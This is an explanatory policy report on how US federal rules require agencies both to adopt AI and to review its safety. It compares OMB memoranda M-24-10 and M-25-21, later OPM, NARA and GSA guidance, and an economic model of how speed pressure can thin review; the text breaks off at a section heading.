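# What happens to internal safety review when governments are told to adopt AI

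## How US law came to ask agencies both to adopt AI and to review it

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) in work that affects people's health, income and liberty. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses predictive models on health records to identify veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. The agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, has planned a trial of AI to speed up prior authorization, an insurer's check before it agrees to pay for a treatment. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) gives both as examples of systems whose mistakes could leave someone without care.

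Federal agencies are required both to adopt AI and to review its safety. An adoption mandate is a law or order that tells agencies to use more AI. Internal safety review is the set of checks an agency makes on its own AI before and during use: testing, a written assessment of possible harm, independent evaluation, monitoring, and the power to switch the system off. An agency with enough staff can meet both demands, but many of the same officials do the work for both, and testing a tool usually delays its use. Most of the detailed requirements for both come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies.

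### From proposal to deployment

The current rules date from April 3, 2025, when OMB's director signed *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually known by its number, M-25-21. It sets duties for each use case, meaning one AI tool or function with one purpose. For example, if a benefits agency wanted software that ranks claims by the likelihood of fraud, so that investigators could open the most suspicious files first, that software would be one use case.

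The agency has to decide whether the tool is high-impact AI, because the heavier duties apply only to that category. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights, safety or access to important government services. OMB presumes that fifteen kinds of use are high-impact, including detecting fraud against government services. An official who believes the ranking tool falls outside the definition must document that view and notify the agency's Chief AI Officer, who is in charge of both promoting AI and overseeing its risks. OMB allows for a high-impact finding with or without human oversight, so it isn't enough that a human investigator makes the final call. The official would have to argue that the ranking is not a principal basis for what happens to the claimant.

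If the tool stays in the category, the agency tests it before deployment. If the vendor does not share its model and code, staff can query the service and study the answers, or give the vendor evaluation data and collect the results. The agency also completes an impact assessment, which covers the tool's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the current way of choosing files, the quality of the data it relies on, its possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the tool then notes any gaps or concerns.

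OMB gives this reviewer no veto. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who signs to accept the risk. OMB encourages agencies to assign that decision, at the lowest appropriate level, to someone who answers for the program's results. In the fraud example, that official may well be the manager who asked for the ranking tool, who knows the work but also has a stake in going ahead.

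Once investigators start to use the rankings, the agency must monitor the tool, train the people who act on it, and give claimants a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. If the tool does not meet these minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using it. The Chief AI Officer can lawfully exempt the tool by certifying it as a pilot of limited scale and duration, or by granting a waiver, a written decision that one particular use need not meet one or more of the practices. Either way, the tool belongs in the agency's AI use case inventory, the yearly list that most agencies publish.

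Much therefore depends on the Chief AI Officer, who often has another job. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, searched for these officials at 266 agencies in 2024 and found 80 on official websites. Of those, 89 percent already held a post such as Chief Information Officer, and the researchers questioned whether they could give AI governance enough priority. About a third of agencies had asked Congress for money for AI. Excluding the Defense Department, the requests for these officials' staff and operations averaged $270,000. Arrangements below that level vary. Langevin reports that the General Services Administration (the government's landlord and purchasing office) has a safety team that looks at possible high-impact uses, while the Department of Labor has an assessment form that assigns each use a risk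 category. A small agency that supervises offenders in Washington was still working out its procedure.

### What Congress wrote

Federal policy paired the two goals before any of these offices existed. According to Wang and colleagues, Executive Order 13859 directed agencies in 2019 to reduce barriers to the use of AI while protecting civil liberties and privacy. On December 3, 2020, President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set principles for trustworthy AI in government and told agencies to list their uses of AI. Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020 later that month and the Advancing American AI Act two years later. Both statutes now appear as notes in the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works* title, and their sections divide as follows.

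| Section | What Congress ordered | Direction | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 act, s. 103 | A center at the General Services Administration to "facilitate the adoption" of AI | Promotion | Expired December 2025 |
| 2020 act, s. 104(a)(2) | OMB to recommend ways of removing barriers to agency use, while protecting civil liberties, civil rights and security | Barrier removal, with a protective condition | OMB must update its guidance every two years for ten years |
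| 2020 act, s. 104(a)(3) | OMB to identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory impact, bias and unintended consequences | Protection | As above |
| 2022 act, s. 7222 | A statement of purposes, among them to promote adoption in line with privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | Promotion, with a protective condition | No end date |
| 2022 act, s. 7224 | OMB to weigh the advice of privacy and civil rights experts and to develop protections for AI contracts; the Department of Homeland Security to write its own AI policies | Protection | Contract provisions end December 2027 |
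| 2022 act, s. 7225 | Agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses and publish them where practicable | Mainly protection, through disclosure | Five years |
| 2022 act, s. 7226 | OMB to see that four AI pilots start within a year, each with a risk evaluation and a mitigation plan | Promotion, with a protective condition | Ends December 2027 |

Section 104(a)(2) requires OMB to "promote the innovative application of those technologies while protecting civil liberties", but Congress gave no rule for cases where the two goals conflict. Even the inventories serve both goals, because Congress also wanted them to show which uses agencies have in common and to inform companies that hope to sell to the government.

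The protective sections impose binding but limited duties. Neither act requires an agency to test a fraud-ranking tool or write an impact assessment for it. Section 7226 comes closest, requiring a risk evaluation and a mitigation plan, but it covers only four pilots. A June 2024 bill, which AGORA's *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024) entry now marks as defunct, would have written risk classification, evaluation and monitoring of agencies' AI into statute. Without it, the checks that the ranking tool must pass rest on a memorandum, which a later OMB director can rewrite. Vought also made clear that M-25-21 creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a claimant cannot rely on it alone to demand a missing assessment.

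Congress also exempted the Department of Defense from the inventory duty and the intelligence agencies from the entire 2022 act.

### What presidents and OMB added

The 2020 act gave OMB 270 days, until September 2021, to issue guidance. OMB missed the deadline by about two and a half years. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which made it federal policy to "advance and govern" the development and use of AI under eight principles, prompted OMB to act. OMB issued the guidance, M-24-10, in March 2024. It set minimum practices for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, and required every agency to name a Chief AI Officer within 60 days and publish a compliance plan within 180.

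Agencies took this round more seriously than earlier ones. Wang and colleagues found that 30 of 35 large agencies had published plans under M-24-10, compared with only 5 of 40 under the 2019 order. A published plan is weak evidence of careful review, but the contrast shows that an order can achieve little if nobody follows up on it.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (reprinted in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*), with the stated purpose of removing policies "that act as barriers to American AI innovation". In April OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which the White House (2025) presented as fulfilling that order. OMB's director, Russell Vought, told agencies to "lean forward" on adoption and to cut bureaucratic bottlenecks. He also kept a set of minimum practices, now for the single category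 of high-impact AI.

America's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) fact sheet describes it as a policy agenda of nearly a hundred federal actions. For agencies' own use of AI, the plan recommended, among other things, a stronger role for the council of Chief AI Officers, a shared purchasing "toolbox" at the General Services Administration, and a mandate that agencies give frontier language models, as far as practicable, to every employee whose work could benefit. A recommendation in the plan needs an order, a memorandum or some other directive behind it to bind an agency.

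The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents to establish what agencies had to do about AI. The underlying legal position is still fairly simple. Congress has asked for both adoption and protection since 2020, and no president has needed a new statute to favor one over the other. Most of the later pressure to adopt AI and nearly all the detail of the safeguards come from executive orders and memoranda, so one signature in April 2025 could change both.

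### Three forms of adoption mandate

An instruction to "use more AI" can mean different things. The loosest form is a general duty to promote AI, which M-25-21 gives to Chief AI Officers. Section 7222 of the 2022 act has a similar aim. An agency can hardly be in breach of such a duty on any given day, so an official who spends three more months testing the fraud tool has not missed any measurable requirement.

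A duty to remove barriers affects review more, because somebody must decide which requirements count as barriers, and review is itself a requirement. Vought ordered agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and gave the 24 largest departments and agencies 180 days to publish a strategy for removing barriers to responsible use. Agencies cannot lawfully use this duty to drop the minimum practices, which are mandatory, but they can use it to drop requirements they had added themselves. OMB encourages agencies to develop further practices, but it also wants risk policies to impose only the minimum number of requirements needed for trustworthy use. An agency with unusually strict review could read this guidance as a reason to keep its extra requirements or to cut them.

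The strictest form of instruction to adopt AI is a numerical target or deadline, such as a set number of systems or users by a given date. The pilots in section 7226 fit this form, but Congress made OMB responsible for them across the government as a whole. M-25-21 sets no quota of AI uses for any civilian agency. Its deadlines concern officials, boards, plans and policies. The firmest and most consequential deadline, April 3, 2026, applied to review, since agencies had to document the minimum practices for high-impact AI by then. Civilian agencies therefore work under the first two forms, while the Defense Department has its own adoption targets.

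### The position in 2026

OMB had issued no successor to M-25-21 by June 24, 2026, the date of the latest entry on its list of memoranda. The one recent memorandum on the list with AI in its title, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers a narrower subject.

Presidential directives in 2026 further encouraged AI adoption but focused mostly on other matters. President Trump opened Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by crediting his administration with "accelerating responsible AI adoption across government". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the order's tasks as hardening federal systems against AI-enabled threats and working with companies on security. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo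 pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported a presidential memorandum from the same month for the national security agencies, much of whose AI falls outside M-25-21. A further order and an industry accord followed in September. The vice president used the occasion to praise cooperation with AI companies over regulation of them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Officials have since begun to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The State Department's instruction on the change does not alter legal language, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*.

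For civilian agencies, the more telling changes came from below OMB. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued a memorandum on AI in federal hiring. Robles (2026), in *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI*, described it as a push for speed. The memo also affects review. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reported OPM's advice that tools which support the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the category that needs closer risk management. Yet OMB lists pre-employment screening and hiring among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. The two positions are compatible only if the tool's output is not a principal basis for the hiring decision, which depends on how much weight recruiters give it in practice.

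The Department of Homeland Security went further in October. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the revised policy lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions on certain uses. Because the policy is the department's own, the new clause cannot by itself remove OMB's conditions for a waiver, which require a written determination about a specific system, and it cannot override a statute. In section 7224 of the 2022 act, Congress specifically directed the department to write AI policies that ensure "full consideration" of privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

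## The 2024 and 2025 federal rules compared

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) gave agencies eight months to put safeguards around AI that affects people's rights or safety. Shalanda Young, OMB's director under President Biden, issued it as memorandum M-24-10, which stayed in force for just over a year before Vought replaced it with M-25-21. He kept her basic design of minimum practices for riskier uses. Most of his changes concern who can take a use out of the risky category and what agencies owe the people affected.

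| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk category | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, with a "principal basis" test | High-impact AI, with the same test | Test kept, categories merged |
| Presumed uses | 28 entries in two lists, where AI controls or significantly influences the outcome | 15 entries, where AI is a principal basis for the decision | Narrowed |
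| Rebutting the presumption | Chief AI Officer only, after a risk assessment; report to OMB within 30 days | An "appropriate" official documents the finding and notifies the Chief AI Officer | Loosened |
| Testing | Real-world testing; agencies should not use AI that fails to show its benefits and control its risks | Pre-deployment testing and a risk mitigation plan | Kept, without the pass mark |
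| Impact assessment | Purpose, benefit, failure modes, people most affected, data quality | Purpose, benefit, data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, reassessment schedule, reviewer's comments, signature | Kept, with different contents |
| Independent review | An office outside the development team checks that benefits outweigh risks | A reviewer outside the development team notes concerns for the official who accepts the risk | Weakened |
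| Notice to individuals | When they deal with a service that relies on AI, and after an adverse decision | Only in pilots, when possible | Dropped |
| Opt-out | A human alternative where practicable, except for fraud detection and some other uses | Only in pilots, when possible | Dropped |
| Appeal | Human consideration and a possible remedy, where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Kept |
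| Discrimination | Compare performance across demographic groups, look for proxies, reduce disparities | Describe data on protected groups and effects on civil rights; monitor for violations of law | Reduced |
| Public input | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to submit feedback, where appropriate | Reduced |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024; one extension of up to a year | April 3, 2026; no extensions | Reset |
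| Waivers | Chief AI Officer only, on two grounds; report to OMB and publish a summary | The same | Kept |
| Pilots | No exemption for real-world use | Exempt if small, short and certified | Added |
| Accepting the risk | No named signatory | A signature, at the "lowest appropriate level" | Added |
| Chief AI Officer | 21 listed duties | 10 listed duties | Shortened |

### Which uses need the safeguards

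Under both memoranda, the risk category depends on the phrase "a principal basis", but OMB did not define the phrase or set a threshold for meeting it. The word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one principal basis, so an AI output could count even if the official also weighs other evidence.

Young's rights-impacting category covered only decisions about a specific person or organization. Vought's definition is wider because it drops that condition, but it no longer includes harm to the climate and environment among the effects that count.

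Vought changed the presumption more. Young presumed that AI was risky if an agency used it to "control or significantly influence" one of the outcomes on her lists. Vought's list covers AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an official can argue that a tool which significantly influences a decision without being a principal basis for it was never presumed high-impact. Under Young's wording, the same tool stayed in the risky category until the Chief AI Officer removed it.

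Vought's list is shorter partly because he merged two overlapping lists. But he also dropped several subjects, including emotion detection, student monitoring, child custody, election systems and the selection of people for financial audits. An agency may still find that such a use meets the general definition, but it no longer has to start by assuming that it does.

Rebutting the presumption also became easier. The 2024 memorandum reserved the decision for the Chief AI Officer, who had to assess the risks of the specific system in its setting, report the scope, reasons and evidence to OMB within 30 days, and certify every year that the finding still held. The 2025 memorandum lets another official make the finding and inform the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can overrule it at any time, and the agency must still publish a summary with its reasons. The 2025 memorandum is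 less clear about when OMB receives these findings. Its body requires Chief AI Officers to provide them on request, but its closing table of deadlines lists them among the items that agencies report every year.

### What changed for the people affected

Both memoranda require agencies to complete an impact assessment. In 2024, Young asked staff to describe how the AI might fail, both on its own and when people used it, and who would suffer most. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency should not use the tool. In 2025, Vought put more weight on costs and savings, and also asked for the possible effects of *not* using AI. He did not require the benefits to outweigh the risks, but he ordered agencies to stop using high-impact AI if they could not properly reduce its risks.

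Independent review differs in the same way. Under M-24-10, an office not directly involved in developing the system had to confirm that the system worked as intended and that its benefits outweighed its risks. The agency had to build that evaluation into a release or oversight process, such as the security authorization that federal systems need before they operate. Under the 2025 memo, the reviewer only advises. M-24-10 also required a human review at least once a year, with new real-world testing, while the 2025 memo requires periodic review "where feasible".

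The largest cuts were to the duties that applied only to rights-impacting AI. Young required agencies to compare a model's performance across demographic groups, check whether apparently neutral data stood in for race or age, and stop relying on the AI for decisions if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. Vought asks staff to describe any data on legally protected groups, document possible effects on civil rights, and monitor for violations of the law. An agency could do all of that without measuring whether its tool makes more mistakes about one group than another.

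Vought also dropped the duty to tell people that AI had contributed to a decision against them. The right to a human review and an appeal remained, but it is harder to use for someone who does not know that AI was involved.

### The fraud-ranking tool under both memoranda

Suppose the benefits agency's fraud-ranking tool scores every claim, and investigators open the 200 highest-scoring files each month. Both memos list fraud detection. Under M-24-10 the presumption clearly applied, because the score heavily influences who faces an investigation, and only the Chief AI Officer could have lifted it.

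Before using the tool, the agency would have had to test it under conditions close to real work and compare its accuracy across demographic groups, since data such as a postal code might act as a proxy for race. Young advised agencies to consider when to ask civil society groups or researchers about a fraud tool's effects, but she did not expect them to consult the people they were investigating. An office outside the project would then have weighed the benefits against the risks. If the tool led the agency to treat a claim as fraudulent, staff would have had to notify the claimant, though they could have waited until notice no longer threatened the investigation. The claimant could not have opted out, because Young exempted AI used solely against fraud.

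Under M-25-21, the program's own staff can argue that the ranking is not a principal basis for any decision about the claimant. If that argument fails, they have to test and assess the tool, but they do not have to compare error rates between groups. Other laws may still require the agency to notify a claimant that her benefits have stopped, but OMB no longer requires it to tell her that an AI ranking led an investigator to review her file.

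The deadlines also differed. Young told agencies to stop using AI that did not comply by December 1, 2024. An agency could ask OMB for a single extension of up to a year for a use that could not feasibly meet the requirements in time, but it had to submit a detailed justification and a plan. Vought offered no extensions, but his replacement memorandum gave every agency, including those that had missed the earlier deadline, until April 2026 to document its compliance.

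### Four ways out of the minimum practices

An agency that does not want to apply one or more of the practices to its ranking tool now has four lawful options.

| Way out | Who decides | Required explanation | Who hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is not a principal basis | An appropriate agency official | Written documentation, with no prescribed contents | The Chief AI Officer, and the public through a summary with reasons |
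| Pilot | The Chief AI Officer | Certification that a program of limited scale and duration may go ahead | The agency, through central tracking |
| Waiver | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate | A risk assessment of the particular system, showing one of two grounds; yearly recertification | OMB within 30 days, and the public through a summary with reasons |
| Discontinued use | The agency | None, as long as it stops safely | No separate notice |

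The two grounds for a waiver are the same as in 2024. The Chief AI Officer must find that meeting a requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A missed adoption goal would not easily meet that standard. OMB receives a report of the waiver but does not have to approve it.

Under the 2025 rules, an agency must give much more explanation to waive even one practice, such as an appeal process, than to find that a tool is not high-impact. That finding removes all the practices at once. In 2024 both routes needed the same official, the same kind of risk assessment and the same report to OMB. A manager in a hurry now has good reason to argue first that the tool is not high-impact and to ask for a waiver only if that fails. Sometimes the manager will be right, since extra safeguards on a tool that barely affects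 decisions would waste staff time. Agencies' inventories and their conduct at the April 2026 deadline help show how often they took each route.

The 2024 rules encouraged pilots as a final stage of testing, but with safeguards in place, and exempted only controlled tests and the evaluation of products before purchase. The 2025 rules add an exemption for pilots in real use, on condition that agencies apply the minimum practices where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. They don't limit how long a pilot can last or how many people it can cover. A one-year trial of the ranking tool in a single state could cover thousands of claims, and an agency would be unlikely to let suspected fraudsters opt out.

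### How the personnel office reads the category

OPM's August 2026 memorandum on hiring is a detailed official attempt to define "principal basis." Federal hiring took 87 days on average, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, and OPM thought agencies were reading the high-impact standard too cautiously. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026) reminded agencies of the administration's 80-day target and advised them to adopt AI at every stage.

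In the view of Scott Kupor, OPM's director, whether a tool falls in the category depends on where the justification for the decision comes from. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, the official's own judgment justifies the decision, and the AI output is generally not a principal basis for it. Kupor did not argue that a human signature is enough to take a tool out of the category. He concluded that four kinds of use usually fall outside it: drafting job announcements and related documents, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a final offer, and analyzing completed hiring.

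A résumé-screening tool that finds the relevant parts of an application and summarizes them against the job's requirements can stay outside the high-impact category if an official then reads the source documents, decides from them, and records reasons that refer to them. The official should be able to reach the same result from the documents alone. If officials in practice just approve what the AI produces, the agency must treat the tool as high-impact. Even a tool that scores and ranks candidates can stay outside the category, provided that each score traces back to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers, and that the certifying official can check how the tool arrived at it.

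This is a reasonable reading of M-25-21, because Vought noted that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the decision. It is also stricter than a rule that accepts any human approval. But it is hard to know whether officials judge independently. Reading every document takes much of the time that the AI was supposed to save, so officials who have to hire faster will be tempted to trust the summary. An agency could find out by having some officials judge the same applications without the AI and comparing the results. But if an agency finds that the tool is not high-impact, it doesn't have to follow practices such as pre-deployment testing. Kupor partly closes this gap by asking for sampling and quality checks in résumé screening, especially where a decision would remove an applicant.

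Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Alder that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he worried that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without counting as high-impact, and he found applicant evaluation the most striking example. Under Young's 2024 wording, a tool for evaluating applicants would have been presumed rights-impacting, and a Chief AI Officer could have accepted Kupor's argument only after a documented risk assessment.

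The memorandum has limited legal force. Kupor consulted OMB but presented the conclusions as OPM's views, and M-25-21 prevails over the memorandum where they conflict. Agencies must still make and document their own findings. Kupor supplied model wording for those findings and told agencies to keep a finding that a tool is not high-impact separate from any waiver request. In either case, agencies have other duties, including applying veterans' preference correctly, providing access for people with disabilities, and offering a way to request reconsideration of an adverse eligibility decision.

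One outside check on hiring tools has weakened. In 2026 OPM removed references to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from federal personnel regulations, after the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines were unlawful. The department objected that they encouraged race-conscious decisions through liability for "disparate impact", which arises when a neutral requirement disadvantages one group more than another. Vought left group comparisons out of the minimum practices, and they now have less support in the hiring rules as well.

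Kupor's test has a mixed result for the fraud-ranking tool. The final decision to stop a payment may rest entirely on what an investigator finds in the file, but the decision to open that file rests mostly on the tool's score. Whether the tool is high-impact then depends on whether an investigation by itself significantly affects the claimant, as it would if the agency froze payments during the investigation.

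### Which AI materials agencies must keep

If the official's independent judgment decides the category, somebody must be able to check that judgment later, which depends partly on which materials the agency keeps. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), which approves the schedules for destroying federal records, addressed this question in its August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. According to the guidance, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether the material is a record depends on what the agency does with it. A prompt that an employee saves in an agency system and circulates to colleagues is probably a record, and so is an output that the agency saves and uses for official business. Results that nobody acts on probably are not.

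NARA lets the agency quickly destroy "transitory" records, which the agency needs for less than 180 days and not for any legal or financial obligation, and "intermediary" records, which serve only to create a later record. An AI summary of a job application could count as intermediary. The agency could then delete it once the official had written the decision, and an auditor could no longer tell whether the official's reasons merely repeated the summary. However, Kupor advises agencies to keep each hiring action documented and auditable, though he leaves the details to them.

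A score from the ranking tool is probably a record if it leads to an investigation. Scores for claims that nobody opened are less certain to count as records, but an evaluator would need them to find fraud the tool missed. Separate records schedules cover the testing, auditing and evaluation of AI systems, so the formal review file is more likely to be kept than everyday evidence of how staff use the tool. NARA's guidance concerns only records law and does not change OMB's safeguards.

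### What vendors must disclose for testing

An agency needs documents and access to do more than query a vendor's product from the outside. Young recommended that agencies obtain information on a product's known limitations and the origin of its training data. Vought encourages them to document the same matters "where practicable". He also announced separate guidance to align AI contracts with his recommendations, and OMB's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, serves that purpose. OMB's memoranda bind agencies, not companies, so an agency can count on a vendor's help only if the contract requires it.

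The General Services Administration (GSA) has since written some of these rights into a standard contract clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the clause took effect on October 19, 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking. The government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. A contractor must report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less accurate within seven days of identifying it. An agency may therefore have used the altered model for some time before being told. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, adds that agencies can run their own benchmarks on the system as their staff use it. Before replacing a major version of a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer 30 days of access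 to both versions at once.

These terms give agencies much of what they need to test a chatbot's behavior, though not necessarily access to its training data. They may not help with the fraud-ranking tool at all. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for AI capabilities in general. The final clause covers only products in which a large language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Many ranking tools are conventional statistical models, so an agency that buys one has to negotiate its own access, even though OMB presumes fraud detection is high-impact.

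### Continuity or weakening

M-25-21 arguably continued the 2024 policy. Vought kept most of the safeguards as requirements when he could have reduced them to recommendations, and he kept the duty to stop using AI that does not comply. The principal-basis test and the grounds for waivers are nearly word for word the same. The signature adds to the policy by giving auditors a named person to question. Some of the duties Vought cut were also weaker than they look, since Young had qualified notice, appeal and opt-out with phrases such as "where practicable".

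The argument that the 2025 rules weakened review is stronger on the points that decide whether a doubtful tool goes ahead. In 2024 a tool's supporters had to persuade a senior official to take it out of the category, or else show an independent office that its benefits outweighed its risks. Under the 2025 text they may be able to take it out of the category or accept the risk themselves. The Chief AI Officer's duties changed in the same direction. Young made these officials responsible for controls to prevent the use of non-compliant AI. Vought asks them to oversee compliance, track high-impact uses and set up the process for independent review, and says their role is to "champion" the agency's AI goals. An agency can still run a review as demanding as the one Young required, but it can also do considerably less and remain within the rules.

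Adoption pressure explains some of these changes better than others. Vought tied the delegation of risk acceptance to speed, writing that it would ensure "that swift action is possible with sufficient guardrails in place". The loss of the demographic tests probably has another cause. Young based her definitions of equity and algorithmic discrimination on President Biden's Executive Order 14091 on racial equity, which Vought does not cite. An administration opposed to that policy might have removed the tests even if it had no interest in faster adoption.

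## Why speed targets can weaken review, and what they did in other fields

OMB's 2025 rules let an agency review its fraud-ranking tool thoroughly or lightly. The choice depends partly on what the agency's officials gain from each option, and economists have a standard model for this kind of decision. Researchers have also studied how time pressure affects the decisions of other government reviewers, mainly those who approve drugs and patents.

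### Rewarding the part of a job that shows

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Tests can measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and teachers have limited time. If a school pays for scores, even a hardworking, honest teacher has a reason to move time from what the test doesn't measure to what it does.

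In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks and finds each extra hour more burdensome than the last. The employer cannot see the effort, only an imperfect measure of the results, and pays a fixed wage plus a reward for each unit of measured performance. When the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, the best reward for task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

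B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from slightly more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. The C terms describe how the worker's burden grows with effort, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. The denominator, which depends on the worker's dislike of risk (r) and the noise in the measure (σ₁²), makes the reward smaller but never changes its sign.

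Suppose an agency values an extra hour spent deploying AI at 4 and an extra hour of review at 6, and each extra hour of deployment takes half an hour from review. The net value of an extra hour of deployment is 4 − 6 × 0.5 = 1, so a small reward for deployment is worthwhile. If an hour of review is worth 10 instead, the net value is 4 − 10 × 0.5 = −1, and the agency should offer no reward for deployment, even though it wants more of it.

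Holmstrom and Milgrom used the same reasoning to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner can check the completion date much more easily than the builder's care, so a bonus would encourage the builder to work faster but less carefully. Commercial buyers, who can specify and inspect standardized work, often include such bonuses in their contracts. In the most extreme version of the model, the worker can shift attention freely between tasks and drops the unmeasured one as soon as the other pays. Most officials would not abandon the unmeasured task entirely, because of their training, professional pride or fear of a scandal.

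For AI, the measured task is deployment, which anyone can track by counting the tools in an agency's inventory. An outsider can also check whether an impact assessment exists, but can't as easily tell whether its writer looked hard for ways the tool could fail. The model therefore suggests that agencies under pressure are more likely to complete the paperwork than to skip it, and to save time on the parts that are hardest to check.

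The model also implies that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and offer strong rewards only to the first. OMB did nearly the opposite when it gave both kinds of task to each Chief AI Officer, although the independent reviewer partly separates them at a lower level.

### Hours per review

Simple arithmetic shows how large the problem could become. If an agency has H staff hours for reviews and n proposed uses of AI, and it classes a share p of them as high-impact, then

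hours per review = H / (p × n)

| Situation | Staff hours (H) | Proposed uses (n) | Share high-impact (p) | Hours per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| Proposals double | 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Proposals and staff hours double | 200 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Proposals double and half are not high-impact | 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Some extra staff hours and a slightly lower share | 160 | 10 | 0.8 | 20 |

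The agency could also keep spending 20 hours on each review and postpone five of the ten tools, but an adoption mandate makes that delay harder to defend.

If staff hours do not grow, the model leads to three predictions. Impact assessments will become less thorough. Agencies will move more uses out of the high-impact category (reclassification), because that lowers p. They will also grant few waivers as long as they have options that take less staff time, because a waiver requires far more justification than a finding that a tool is not high-impact.

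Each of these outcomes could also have an innocent cause. If the five new tools all transcribe meetings, p falls by half even though no official has reclassified anything. An assessment may be shorter because the agency has a better template, and an agency that meets every requirement needs no waivers. Counts of high-impact uses and waivers alone cannot confirm the model. To confirm it, a researcher would have to follow the same tool from year to year or read the assessments.

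### When review and adoption help each other

If work on one task instead makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best reward for the measured task goes up. In the earlier example, if each extra hour of deployment led staff to do half an hour more of review, the top line would be 4 + 6 × 0.5 = 7. Economists call tasks complements when work on one makes the other easier, and substitutes when they compete for effort. Whether an adoption mandate harms review depends largely on whether deployment and review are complements or substitutes at the agency.

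There are good reasons to think that review and adoption can help each other. A manager who knows from the start what the reviewer will ask for can collect the evidence while building the tool. Staff who have tested one fraud-ranking tool can reuse the data and the method for the next. If the first of ten similar tools takes 20 hours to review and each of the others takes 8, the agency needs 92 hours. It can double its proposals from five to ten without exceeding its 100 hours or doing worse reviews. A record of sound reviews may also make front-line staff more willing to use a tool.

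Business research offers some support for this view. *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that firms that pursue efficiency and quality together can discover changes that improve both. Firms handle the added demands of a second goal more easily if people often coordinate face to face, and less easily if they rely on information technology to coordinate. However, a firm usually finds out that its quality has fallen when customers leave, and a claimant whose file goes to the top of a fraud list can't switch to another benefits agency.

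An adoption drive may also bring money for reviewers, as a push for faster review did in US drug regulation. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Its drug center had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. Congress therefore raised reviewer hours (H in the arithmetic) while demanding speed. An AI budget protects review this way only if some of it pays for reviewers and their hours grow as fast as the number of high-impact proposals.

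### Agencies with more than one goal

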